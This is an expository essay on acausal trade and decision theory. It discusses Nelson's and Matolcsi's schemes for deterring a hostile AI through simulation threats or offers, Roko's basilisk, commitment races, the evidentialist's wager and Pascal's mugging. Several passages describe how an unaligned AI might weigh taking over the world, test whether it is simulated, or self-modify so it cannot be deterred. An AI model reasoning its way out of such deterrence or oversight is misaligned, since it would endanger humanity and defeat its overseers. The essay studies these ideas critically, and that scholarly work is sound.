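If Aster can't find out how Briar decides, it could build a copy of Briar and deal with that instead. The copy would be within reach, so Aster could reward or punish it. If the real Briar couldn't tell whether it was the copy, it too would have a reason to do what Aster wanted.

Rolf Nelson proposed a scheme like this on a mailing list in 2007, as a last defence against a hostile AI. People would promise publicly that if they succeeded in building a friendly AI, they would ask it to simulate the hostile AI they might have built by mistake. The simulated AI would get the same inputs as the real one, up to the point where it believed it was about to destroy humanity. They would switch it off if it went ahead, but if it spared humanity they would let it achieve its goal, which in Nelson's example was to calculate a number to 400 decimal places. A hostile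 AI in the real world would have read about the promise on the internet and could not rule out that it was the simulated one.

Even a CDT agent can take this deal into account. The simulators respond to what the simulated AI does, so the reward is a causal effect of its choice. A CDT agent that might be in the simulation has to count that reward, weighted by the probability that it is simulated. The influence on the real AI is still acausal, because in the real AI's world nobody built the friendly AI and nobody will reward the real AI for its choice.

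In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga discussed a human case in which Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him, in surroundings that look the same, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil would surrender, because he should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate, but Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson guessed that Elga would refuse to surrender. Nelson also admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever give in to his argument; he was asking only whether an AI might.

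### The target's calculation

Let s be the probability the AI assigns to being in the simulation. In the real world, complying costs it a share c of the resources it could otherwise control. In the simulation, complying earns it R, measured on the same scale, and refusing earns it nothing. It should comply if

sR > (1 − s)c

If c is one billionth and R is one thousandth, s need only exceed about one in a million.

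In a draft on his blog, Nelson worked through a case with a higher threshold. An AI that wants only to maximise its reward signal gets 1 if it takes over the world without regard for the inhabitants, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable autonomy. In the simulation, it gets 0.999 for leaving them autonomy and 0 otherwise. Since c is 0.001 and R is 0.999, the AI should comply if s is more than one in a thousand.

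Nelson's AI has a formula for s because it is a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reasoner. It considers computer programs that would produce its observations, and halves the probability of a program for each additional bit of length. The real and simulated histories are nearly the same, so their programs differ mainly in how they locate the AI, for example as the first powerful AI or as the second. The AI complies as long as the program for the simulated case is at most about ten bits longer than the program for the real one. But nobody knows how to write either program, and a difference of ten bits could depend on the choice of programming language.

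The AI might also try to find out whether it is in a simulation. Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, reports a correspondent's suggestion that the AI could use more and more computing power to see whether its universe had a limit. *Message to Any Future AI*, which takes up Nelson's scheme, argues that most such simulations have several levels, so an AI that got out of one level might still be in another. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes instead that the simulators reward only an AI that binds itself to spare humanity before it investigates. Like Ann before she met the postal worker, the AI has a reason to cooperate only while it lacks certain information.

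Matolcsi's basic offer is ten planets in the simulators' universe for sparing one planet. An AI that values every planet equally should accept if s is more than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. But the AI might lose much more than one planet if the fastest way to start colonising space would make Earth uninhabitable, because sparing humanity would then delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe passes out of reach each year. Allowing for alien civilisations that might also be expanding, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than one part in 100 million. If there are 10²² planets within reach, that could be as many as 100 trillion planets, and an offer of ten would be far too small. Matolcsi would promise such an AI more than it expected to lose, but nobody making the promise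 today knows how much it would expect to lose.

Other AIs would be much easier to satisfy. One that wanted only to survive, or to complete a limited task, would lose almost nothing by giving up a planet or waiting a year. At the other extreme, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's updated list of problems, describes an AI that values every share of the cosmos equally. For this AI, even a tiny concession carries a substantial minimum loss or risk. If the simulators would not offer enough to make up for that minimum, no deal is possible.

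The AI also has to judge whether the simulators would keep their promise. They could pay only after they had survived, when paying would no longer protect them. One of Matolcsi's readers compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised one hundred-millionth of his wealth would usually keep his word. The reader answered that even this share might matter a great deal to future utilitarians, who would never run out of good uses for it. So s has to be the probability of being in a simulation whose owners pay, which is lower than the probability of being in any simulation.

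The people making the promise also have to estimate its payoff. Nelson suggested an "Open Promise", in which they would ask a friendly AI, once it existed, which promise would have been best to make, and then keep that one. He required that keeping it use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources and raise humanity's expected utility by at least the same proportion. If humanity has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed, the promise would have to reduce this to 49.9995 per cent, so it would have to work on at least one hostile AI in 100,000. The Open Promise leaves the choice of terms to an AI that can calculate them better, but people still have to guess now whether it would work that often.

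### When rival simulators want the opposite

Now suppose there might also be rival simulators who reward the AI with the same R for refusing. Let s₁ be the probability that the AI is in a simulation run by the friends of humanity, and s₂ the probability that it is in one run by their rivals. It should comply if

(s₁ − s₂)R > (1 − s₁ − s₂)c

With c at one billionth and R at one thousandth, s₁ has to exceed s₂ by about one in a million for complying to be worthwhile. If s₁ is 3 per cent and s₂ is 2 per cent, the AI expects to gain about ten thousand times what it would give up in the real world by complying. If the figures are reversed, it expects to lose about as much. An AI whose guesses could each be wrong by a percentage point therefore can't tell whether complying is very good or very bad for it. Making c smaller doesn't help, because c hardly affects the result.

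This is a form of the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that if one possible god rewards belief, another might reward disbelief. The objection applies equally if the rivals punish compliance by taking away R instead of rewarding refusal with R, because the condition for complying is the same.

Opposite demands cancel only if probability multiplied by stake is the same on both sides, and not knowing the two products is no reason to think they are equal. Matolcsi argues that in this case they differ. An AI about to take over the Earth would ask who might want to simulate that moment, and the most obvious candidates are the descendants of Earth's civilisation. He thinks that friendly descendants have at least as good a reason to run such simulations as hostile ones. A simulator would need a stranger motive to reward AIs for exterminating humans than for sparing them. Some people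 have also said publicly that they would reward an AI for sparing humans, and Matolcsi published his own offer mainly to give the AI this evidence.

However, one possible rival is the AI itself. Matolcsi concedes that it could conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and reward the copies that had seized everything. One of his readers pointed out that if AIs usually win, each would need to run only a few simulations. If humans prevail in one history out of a hundred and then run 1,000 simulations, the AIs in the other 99 could match them by running about ten each. The same reader doubted that this arms race would happen, because he thought sensible agents would trade according to their chances of winning and ignore the number of simulations.

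Other simulators might want something unrelated to humanity. In a comment on Nelson's first list, Michael Vassar suggested that the AI might know of a more probable kind of simulation that had not occurred to us. Nelson later accepted that such rival arguments could completely overwhelm his own. Matolcsi agrees this is possible, but doubts that many hypotheses about the simulators are roughly as likely as a successful humanity.

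The demands of many possible simulators don't necessarily cancel. If one wants humans spared and another wants octopuses spared, the AI can do both. A thousand compatible demands that each require a billionth of its resources would take up a millionth in total. So the AI might not need to compare the probabilities of these simulators, if each is likely enough to justify the few resources its demand requires. It does need to compare them when two simulators want incompatible things done with the same planet.

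### Why it can pay to ignore threats

These calculations assume that the target has to guess the probability of a reward or punishment but can't change it. Yet simulators choose whom to simulate, and they have less reason to simulate an agent that would ignore them. Agents that make threats without simulations also have less reason to threaten such an agent.

Suppose that Aster wants Briar to give up its blood sports, and could punish Briar by destroying art in its own world. Stopping the games is worth 100 units to Aster, and carrying out the punishment costs it 1. If Briar gives in with probability g, the policy of punishing is worth

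100g − (1 − g)

units to Aster, so it is worth adopting if g is more than about 1 per cent.

Briar loses 10 units if it gives in and 30 if it is punished. If Aster can tell that Briar is the kind of civilisation that gives in, Aster adopts the policy, and Briar loses 10. If Briar is the kind that ignores threats, it loses 30 only if Aster threatens it anyway, so it does better by ignoring threats if the chance of that threat is below one third. But punishing Briar takes so few of Aster's resources that Aster will be deterred only if it is about 99 per cent sure that Briar would not give in. Briar therefore has to estimate how much its own policy influences Aster's, and it has no way to measure this.

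In 2010, a critic on LessWrong applied this reasoning to Nelson's proposal. A hostile AI would have an incentive to modify itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it later would find that it had already done so, and the threat would be useless. Another reader replied that the simulators could intend to carry out the threat whether or not the AI had modified itself. If the AI foresaw this, it might decide not to modify itself.

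A further reply gave a formula. The AI should modify itself only if

(chance of success if it destroys the Earth) × (chance that it is not in a simulation) > (chance of success if it spares the Earth)

If the two chances of success are 99 and 95 per cent, the AI should modify itself only if the probability that it is in a simulation is below about 4 per cent. But the formula assumes that this probability stays the same whatever the AI does, and the original critic would deny that. If simulators don't simulate AIs that have made themselves unable to understand threats, the modification reduces the probability of being in a simulation. The two sides disagree about whether the AI adapts to the simulators or the simulators adapt to the AI, and the payoffs don't settle this.

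Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in 2019 as a commitment race. When each side gains by committing first, each has a reason to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before thinking the matter through. Between agents that can't observe each other, the first to commit is the one whose policy the other treats as fixed, which has little to do with when either committed. If Aster commits to carrying out its threat whatever happens, and Briar commits to ignoring all threats, Aster loses 1 unit and Briar loses 30. Both would have been better off if Aster had made no threat, or if Briar had given in.

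*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains why even intelligent agents might not avoid an outcome that is so bad for both. A strategy can be the best one available given an agent's uncertainty and still turn out badly. If Briar thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Aster will threaten it regardless, Briar loses 6 units on average by ignoring threats, compared with 10 by giving in. Ignoring threats is then the correct choice, even in the cases where Aster punishes Briar.

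Bounded agents find it particularly hard to decide how long to think before choosing a policy. If Briar thinks hard about Aster first, it may conclude that Aster is already committed, and then giving in looks better. If Briar commits without thinking, it may provoke a punishment it could have foreseen. To weigh these risks, Briar would need some idea of what it would find out by thinking.

### Threats in ordinary acausal trade

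A threat can also change the terms of a trade without being carried out, by moving the disagreement point in Treutlein's model. Suppose Aster and Briar can produce 100 units together and divide them however they like, while each would get 30 without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 50. Now suppose Aster can commit to a fallback that leaves it with 25 units and Briar with 5. With this new disagreement point, the same solution gives Aster 60 and Briar 40.

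Briar's share therefore depends on whether its partners let threats affect the division. If Aster insists on the second division and Briar on the first, they claim 110 units between them, and the deal may fail. Even an agent that never intends to threaten anyone needs a view on whether threats will affect the division before it can estimate its gains from trade.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who described it in 2010. He suggested that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. Once the AI exists, punishing them achieves nothing, so the policy makes sense only if people predict it beforehand and give in, and the AI has no reason to adopt it toward someone who never would.

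People also can't examine an AI that doesn't exist yet, so their decision to help can't depend on whether it would carry out the punishment. The AI could benefit from their fear without punishing anyone. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) briefly gives a similar reason why the basilisk fails. An agent has no motive to carry out a threat unless its target can verify that it will, and a target that follows CDT has no motive to verify this.

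The many gods objection applies too. A different AI might punish people for helping its competitor, or for giving in to threats. To estimate what helping is worth, a person would have to compare how likely such AIs are while knowing almost nothing about any of them.

### Deals between branches of history

Matolcsi tries to avoid these problems by making an offer instead of a threat. An AI that refused to spare humanity in one of his simulations would still get a computer to run on, so most AIs should be glad that the simulators existed. But Nelson's 2012 list includes the possibility that an AI would see any deterrence of this kind as coercion and ignore it or retaliate.

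Matolcsi also describes his proposal as a form of acausal trade. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, there may be branches of history where humans build an AI that shares their values, and others where an AI takes over. People in the successful branches could reward simulated copies of the AIs that took over in other branches, and the AIs that really took over would spare the people in their own branches.

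Let p be the share of branches in which humans prevail. In each of these, they run N simulations and pay R to every AI that complies. There are then pN simulated AIs for every 1 − p real ones, so the ratio of s to 1 − s is pN to 1 − p. If f is the total payment NR, as a share of the resources in a successful branch, the condition for complying becomes

pf > (1 − p)c

The number of simulations doesn't affect the result. Matolcsi accepts that an AI that maximises its expected resources would care only about the total number of planets it receives, so one simulation that gave it 10 million planets would be as good as a million that gave it ten each. He still prefers to run many, because an AI that reasoned less consistently might be swayed more by a high probability of being in a simulation.

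If humans prevail in 20 per cent of branches and c is one billionth, they have to give up more than four billionths of their resources. Although that share seems small, Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, gives reasons for doubting that such trades would work. He imagines a "paperclipper", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would leave something to humans only if the deal got it more paperclips, not out of goodwill towards fellow traders.

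He mainly argues against a deal in which people release a paperclipper from confinement in return for half the universe. The AI has a reason to hand over half only if their decision to release it depends on whether it really would. People who can't understand its mind might put the chance that it keeps the deal at 50 per cent, and release it because their expected share is a quarter of the universe. But they would also release a treacherous AI, which would look the same to them and end up with twice as many paperclips. Matolcsi's simulators are in a stronger position because they have a superintelligent AI to check what the simulated AI has done and whether its commitment is real.

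In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares also objected that a 20 per cent chance of success need not mean success in 20 per cent of branches. If we don't know how hard it is to build a friendly AI, we might be 20 per cent confident of succeeding even though nearly every branch from here has the same outcome. An AI that has taken over would count its victory as evidence that humans nearly always lose. If humans needed 75 separate coin tosses to go their way, p, the share of branches where they succeed, would be about one in 4 × 10²². With 10²² stars in each branch, the survivors could give the AI everything they had and still not compensate it for sparing a single star.

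Matolcsi answers that there is no need to start counting from the present, because histories that separated 200 years ago could differ much more in how well they handled AI. He thinks the AI only has to believe in civilisations similar enough to ours that someone in them would make the same promise. This makes a reasonable value of p more plausible but also makes p harder to estimate, because the AI has to decide which civilisations are similar enough to include.

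Soares also objected that survivors would not know what to offer, because the AIs that won elsewhere would want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggests that survivors simulate how humans might have created AIs, sample the AIs that result, and reward each kind in proportion to how often it appears. If 1 per cent of the victorious AIs want obelisks, about 1 per cent of the rewards go to them. The condition for complying is then the same for every kind, and no AI needs to know how common its own goals are.

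It is less certain that survivors would want to make the trade. They would give up more planets in their own branch than the AIs would spare in others, which Matolcsi admits is a bad deal for a total utilitarian. He relies on people like himself, who care more about whether their friends and their friends' children live than about a few extra planets. If such people control a thousandth of all resources and devote a hundred-thousandth of their share to the scheme, they give up one hundred-millionth of all resources. With c at one billionth, this is enough if humans prevail in 20 per cent of branches, but not if they prevail in 5 per cent.

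The scheme would also do little to protect people during the takeover. An AI competing with other AIs might raise its chance of winning by using weapons of mass destruction, and Matolcsi doesn't think his offer would deter it. If not using them reduced its chance of controlling the universe by one percentage point, c would be a hundredth. A reward of one thousandth would then persuade it only if it were more than 91 per cent sure that it was in a simulation.

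### Deals with worlds where logic seems different

Logic and mathematics alone might imply that humans can't build a friendly AI. In that case there would be no successful branch to reward anyone, however far back the counting started. *Karma Tests* proposes that future simulators could get around this by editing the minds of simulated agents so that they never noticed certain parts of mathematics and logic. Some of these agents would wrongly conclude that they had been bound to win and that nobody could challenge them. The simulators would then reward the ones that treated weaker agents kindly. A real AI that seemed to have proved that humans never had a chance could not fully trust its proof, because it might be taking such a test.

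The author says the tests would give an AI only a remote possibility that it couldn't rule out. The hope is that the AI would spend one billionth of the universe on being kind to humans. The author suggests that the reward might be vastly larger than the AI's entire universe, so the argument may rest on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

One commenter objected that a few humans planning such tests would be little evidence that the tests are common, since a civilisation that had never feared losing control of its AI would have no obvious reason to run them. The author replied that any conflict in which one side feared total defeat could provide a motive.

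Matolcsi, who also commented, had a more basic objection. It might be very hard for the AI to find the right distribution of counterfactual agents to deal with and work out what they want. They might want it to protect humans, octopuses or even rocks. The author answered that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for them. Matolcsi replied that there might not be enough room if "agent" and "existing" had looser meanings. The AI also can't assume that few of these beings enjoy torture. It might assume this if they had all evolved, but beings in a world with a different logic might have come about in some other way. Even the usual preference for simple hypotheses might fail there. Matolcsi thinks such deals are eventually worth attempting, but sees a decent chance that they won't work at all.

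He would begin with deals between the humans and AIs that could have won the AI race in branches that have separated since the release of ChatGPT. This group could then make deals with the winners in branches that separated earlier, and so on. The nearest partners are the easiest to identify, and an AI could reasonably guess what they want. But if Soares is right that the outcome was almost settled by then, humans prevail in hardly any of the nearest branches and would have very little to offer in a trade.

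## Tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs

An AI that spared humanity because of the karma tests would be acting on a remote chance of an enormous reward. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning even when they can't find a mistake in it. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

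The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Nelson's AI could not make the probability that the stranger is telling the truth small enough to ignore. The AI halves the probability of a hypothesis for each additional bit in its description. Because a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, including that number makes the hypothesis only slightly longer while raising the stakes enormously. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory account of why paying was wrong.

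*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. Pascal wants as many happy days of life as possible, and the contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal expects to gain 100 days for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet. The promise is finite, so Pascal can't reject it by arguing that infinite values lead to paradoxes.

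A choice is Pascal-like only if the stakes are high and the probability is tiny. A reference entry also titled *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the probability. Even one in a million may not be small enough. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against risks of that size. Nobody has identified an exact cutoff between one in a million and one in 10 quadrillion.

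A mugger doesn't need to claim magic powers, either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger shows Pascal published estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion people to live. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would then save a thousand lives on average. A choice can therefore involve a tiny probability of an enormous payoff even if every fact behind it is plausible.

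### Which acausal deals resemble the mugging

Deterrence can come closest to combining a tiny probability with an enormous payoff, because whoever makes the threat or promise also chooses its size. If the target thinks the chance is too small, the other side can offer a larger reward, as the simulators in the karma tests could. But Nelson's original scheme combines a small probability with a small reward. In the earlier example, a thousandth of the AI's resources was enough if the AI's chance of being in the simulation exceeded about one in a million.

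Trade with one specific partner is Pascal-like if the partner probably doesn't exist. If there is only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that a civilisation wants apples left in a particular place, it has to offer more than 10¹⁰⁰ times what an apple is worth to make leaving one worthwhile. In a universe so large that every possible civilisation exists somewhere, 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ might instead be the share of civilisations that want the apples. The partner would then almost certainly exist, though it might not be worth finding.

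In ECL, small numbers can enter in two places. An agent might have a low credence in EDT, or it might think its correlation with each partner is weak.

### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, consider someone with a low credence in EDT. They argue that if she is altruistic, she should usually do what EDT recommends anyway. (Oesterheld and Treutlein are among the co-authors.)

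Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. One box certainly contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box contains ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, predicted that Ann would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. According to CDT, Ann saves one more life by taking both boxes. According to EDT, she should expect to save 9.9 lives if she takes only the second box and 1.1 if she takes both, a difference of 8.8.

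Suppose Ann's credence is 1 per cent in EDT and 99 per cent in CDT. If she weights each theory's stakes by her credence, EDT counts for 0.088 lives and CDT for 0.99, so she should take both boxes. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as high to change this.

In a large world, EDT's stakes could easily be that high. Suppose agents elsewhere face the same choice, and Ann's taking one box is evidence that raises the probability of each of them doing the same by 1 percentage point. Each agent then adds a hundredth of 8.8 lives to EDT's stakes. CDT's stakes don't change, because Ann's choice causes nothing elsewhere. It takes 1,025 such agents to raise EDT's stakes by the required factor. MacAskill and colleagues consider this number conservative, since Bostrom has estimated that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

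The argument applies to acausal deals too, if Ann cares about distant places. Suppose she would lose 10 units by joining a deal according to CDT, but gain 1,000 according to EDT. She should then join if her credence in EDT is above about 1 per cent.

### Objections to the wager

Some philosophers think an agent should simply follow the correct decision theory, or the one it finds most likely, without weighing the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues answer with two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the predictable box contains a million doses of the cure if the predictor expects Ann to take only that box, and the other box contains a stick of gum. Most people would take only the predictable box, because according to CDT they would lose only the gum. In the second, the other box certainly contains a million doses, and the predictable box contains a million doses and the gum if the predictor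 expects Ann to take only that box. It now seems right to take both, because a million lives are at stake according to CDT and only the gum according to EDT. An agent who weighs the stakes would make both of these choices, while each theory alone recommends only one of them.

However, a rule for weighing decision theories is itself a kind of decision theory, and Ann may be unsure about it too. She would then need another rule to weigh the possible rules, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

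Ann also has to compare the stakes on a common scale. This was difficult when she was unsure of her values, because a unit of value on one moral view might not equal a unit on another. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it is easier here because EDT and CDT both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and disagree only about which probability to use. Ann can therefore use the same values for both.

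A critic might say that this favours EDT from the start, much as a similar comparison favours total utilitarianism, which values the sum of well-being, over average utilitarianism, which values the average. If the two theories count a benefit equally in a world with one person, then in a world with a billion people, total utilitarianism counts a benefit to everyone a billion times as much as average utilitarianism does. Its verdict would prevail in almost every case where the two conflict, which many philosophers take as a reason not to compare them this way.

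MacAskill and colleagues reply that their comparison can also favour CDT. Suppose one box contains $10,000 for charity and the other may contain $20,000. Ann has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, faces the same problem with half the money, and gives his winnings to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. CDT's stakes are still $10,000, but EDT's fall from $9,600 to $4,800 because Ann's good choice is also evidence that her twin chooses successfully. But they think such cases are rare in a large world, so someone who accepts their comparison will still follow EDT nearly every time the theories disagree.

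Some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what Ann does. MacAskill and colleagues say it would be a striking coincidence if these agents exactly balanced those who choose as she does. If the opposite group were larger, EDT would tell her to take both boxes, and its stakes would still be higher. This answer is incomplete because Ann has to calculate the stakes from her own credences. If she has no idea which group is larger, the two possibilities can cancel in her calculation even though the real numbers differ. She needs some reason to expect more agents like herself. Oesterheld argues that if Ann learned that a randomly chosen agent cooperated, she would surely raise her estimate of how many others do, and that an algorithm that reverses its own conclusions makes little evolutionary sense.

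The wager is not Pascal-like at a 1 per cent credence in EDT, but the same calculation works at much lower credences. With 10 million agents correlated at 1 percentage point, EDT's stakes are about 880,000 lives, so a credence of a little over one in 880,000 is enough to favour EDT. With 10¹⁶ agents, about one in 10¹⁵ is enough. MacAskill and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the two credences "aren't very different", and about a fifth of decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who gives EDT a similar credence has an ordinary reason to consider its stakes, but someone who thinks EDT is almost certainly confused, and follows it only because the world is so large, is in much the same position as Pascal.

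### Independent and shared influence

Oesterheld considers whether ECL is Pascal-like for someone who already accepts EDT or something similar. He expects our correlations with most distant agents to be weak, and supposes that 99.99 per cent of those agents might have no correlation with us. But if a billion agents remain, and Ann's cooperation is evidence that raises the probability of each one cooperating by 1 percentage point, she can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

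He compares this to a box of a million balls, each of which independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any given ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls, close to the expected 1,000.

The conclusion changes if the draws aren't independent. Suppose that all the balls are the same colour, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are all blue. The expected number of blue balls is still 1,000, but there are probably none. In an intermediate case, there is a 10 per cent chance that the box contains any blue balls, and if it does, each ball independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being blue.

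| How the balls get their colours | Expected number of blue balls | Chance that none is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently, 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 10% chance of any blue, then each 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| All together, 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Only the last case has the structure of Pascal's mugging, with the whole expected value resting on one unlikely event. (It would take much longer odds than 1 in 1,000 to make it a full example.)

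Oesterheld's reply requires the other agents' decisions to be mostly independent of one another, which may seem odd. If Ann's choice is evidence about theirs because they share something with her, they presumably share it with each other too.

Acausal trade with many agents doesn't necessarily depend on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Suppose Ann thinks that between 40 and 60 per cent of a million similar agents cooperate. She might estimate the share at 50.5 per cent if she cooperates and 49.5 per cent if she defects. Her cooperation is then evidence of 10,000 more cooperators, and this estimate doesn't depend mainly on an unlikely hypothesis. Alternatively, she might think there is a 1 per cent chance that all million agents choose exactly as she does, and that otherwise her choice is no evidence about theirs. In both cases, the correlation is 1 percentage point and the expected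 number of additional cooperators is 10,000. But in the second case, there is a 99 per cent chance that she gives something up and gets nothing for it. Ann could therefore estimate the correlation accurately and still not know how much of a gamble the deal is.

Any of several other factors could remove the whole payoff. If CDT is correct, correlation with other agents gives Ann no reason to cooperate, however many of them there are. The universe might be too small to contain any partners. Her choice might be correlated only with those of near-copies, who mostly share her values and so have little to trade. Oesterheld doubts this, because agents with very different minds and values can use the same decision theory. Cooperators might also share a bias that makes them all misjudge what others want, so their mistakes would add up instead of averaging out.

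Ann should therefore estimate the chance that these shared conditions hold before she adds up the agents. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the universe is large enough, a 30 per cent chance that correlations give her a reason to act, a 20 per cent chance that her correlations extend to agents with other values, and a 50 per cent chance that cooperators are roughly right about what others want. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is 1.5 per cent. If they do all hold, there are so many agents that some return is almost certain. A 1.5 per cent chance is low, but people start businesses and run for office at similar odds. The choice would become Pascal-like if Ann put any one of the four chances at one in a quadrillion.

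Large numbers of agents can make other long shots less of a gamble. Suppose Ann can support a project that has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe on her planet. If a billion agents on other planets have the same opportunity, and her support makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, she can expect 10 million more projects to get support and about ten of them to succeed. But this also depends on the projects succeeding or failing independently. If the project is based on an error that all the agents share, she can expect all 10 million to fail.

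### When the sum has no value

An expected value is a sum over possibilities, and some infinite sums don't converge. Suppose Ann lists hypotheses about an acausal deal. The first has a probability of 1/2 and a payoff of 3, and the second has a probability of 1/4 and a payoff of −9. With each further hypothesis, the probability halves and the payoff triples and changes sign. If she stops after ten hypotheses, the deal has an expected value of about −34. If she considers one more, it is about +52. A bounded agent has to stop somewhere, so it always gets an answer, but here the answer depends on where it stops.

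de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that an ideal reasoner can't escape this problem by considering every hypothesis. His agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, with a minimum that is itself computable. Its utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions worth more than any given amount.

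The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n computer programs outputs. As n increases, this number repeatedly overtakes every computable function. For each program that outputs a number, there is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and will later provide at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink faster than some computable rate, so infinitely many of the environments each add at least 1 to the sum. This makes the expected utility of every policy infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc had already proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that, in a simpler setting, a computable utility function has definite expected values if and only if it is bounded.

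The 2009 theorem doesn't directly apply to acausal deals, because its agent cares only about its own perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. Ann will never perceive what distant partners do for her, so a utility function that includes their contributions doesn't depend only on her perceptions. De Blanc thinks his argument might extend to some other kinds of utility function, but he doesn't prove it.

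Even if every policy has a definite value, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function for which an agent should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step. A civilisation could be in this position if it gained more from a deal the longer it prepared, without limit, and gained nothing if it never joined.

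### Infinite worlds

If the universe contains infinitely many copies of Ann, the sum may be infinite whatever she does. In standard arithmetic, the total number of lives saved is no larger if infinitely many agents each save ten lives than if they each save one. EDT would then seem indifferent between taking one box and taking both.

MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that avoids this conclusion. The rule compares the expected values of acts within a region around Ann as that region grows without limit. One act is better than another if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. Under this rule, EDT recommends taking one box as long as agents who choose as Ann does outnumber those who do the opposite in all sufficiently large regions.

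Under this rule, the wager also succeeds at any credence in EDT above zero. EDT's stakes grow with the region while CDT's stay the same, so EDT's stakes eventually outweigh CDT's even if Ann's credence in EDT is one in 10 quadrillion. MacAskill and colleagues present this as a success for the wager, but a sceptic could see it as a reason to reject the rule, because Ann's doubts about EDT no longer affect the result.

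The rule has another problem, which they acknowledge. Suppose we rearrange people so that everyone saved by agents who do the opposite of what Ann does is closer to her than anyone saved by agents who choose as she does. The rule then recommends taking both boxes, although nobody is better or worse off. To avoid this, we would probably have to accept that many infinite worlds can't be compared at all, in which case the wager might have no answer.

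### Remedies and what they cost

De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. If no outcome can be worth more than a fixed amount to Ann, a mugger can't make up for ever smaller probabilities with ever larger promises, and every expected value is finite. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay that compares several remedies, objects that it is unclear where to set the limit. If the limit is too high, the agent is still open to some muggings, and if it is too low, the agent could reach it and have no reason to do anything more.

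In a large universe, a limit on utility can also remove the benefits of ECL. Suppose Ann's utility is 100n/(n + 1,000,000), where n is the number of flourishing worlds. The first million worlds are worth 50 units to her, and her utility can never exceed 100. If a trillion already exist, another million are worth only about a ten-billionth of a unit. The universe contains many partners for her, but it also contains so many flourishing worlds that she is already close to her limit. She could apply the limit only to the difference her own choice makes, but she would then have to explain why the same million worlds matter more when they result from her choice.

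Another remedy is to lower the probability as the stakes grow. Bostrom's Pascal makes the mugger's task easy by stating a probability before hearing the final offer. Robin Hanson suggested, in response to Yudkowsky, that the more people someone claims to affect, the less credible the claim should be. If 20 quadrillion people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that Pascal is one of those few might be about 1 in 20 quadrillion. A probability that small roughly cancels the size of the threat.

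*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the same rule would make us far too pessimistic about ordinary problems. Global warming could affect trillions of future people, so we would have to start by assuming that our chance of doing anything about it is around one in trillions. A mugger can also still succeed with a large enough offer if probabilities shrink more slowly than the stakes grow. If they shrink faster, someone who refuses to hand over $20 might agree to hand over a penny 2,000 times.

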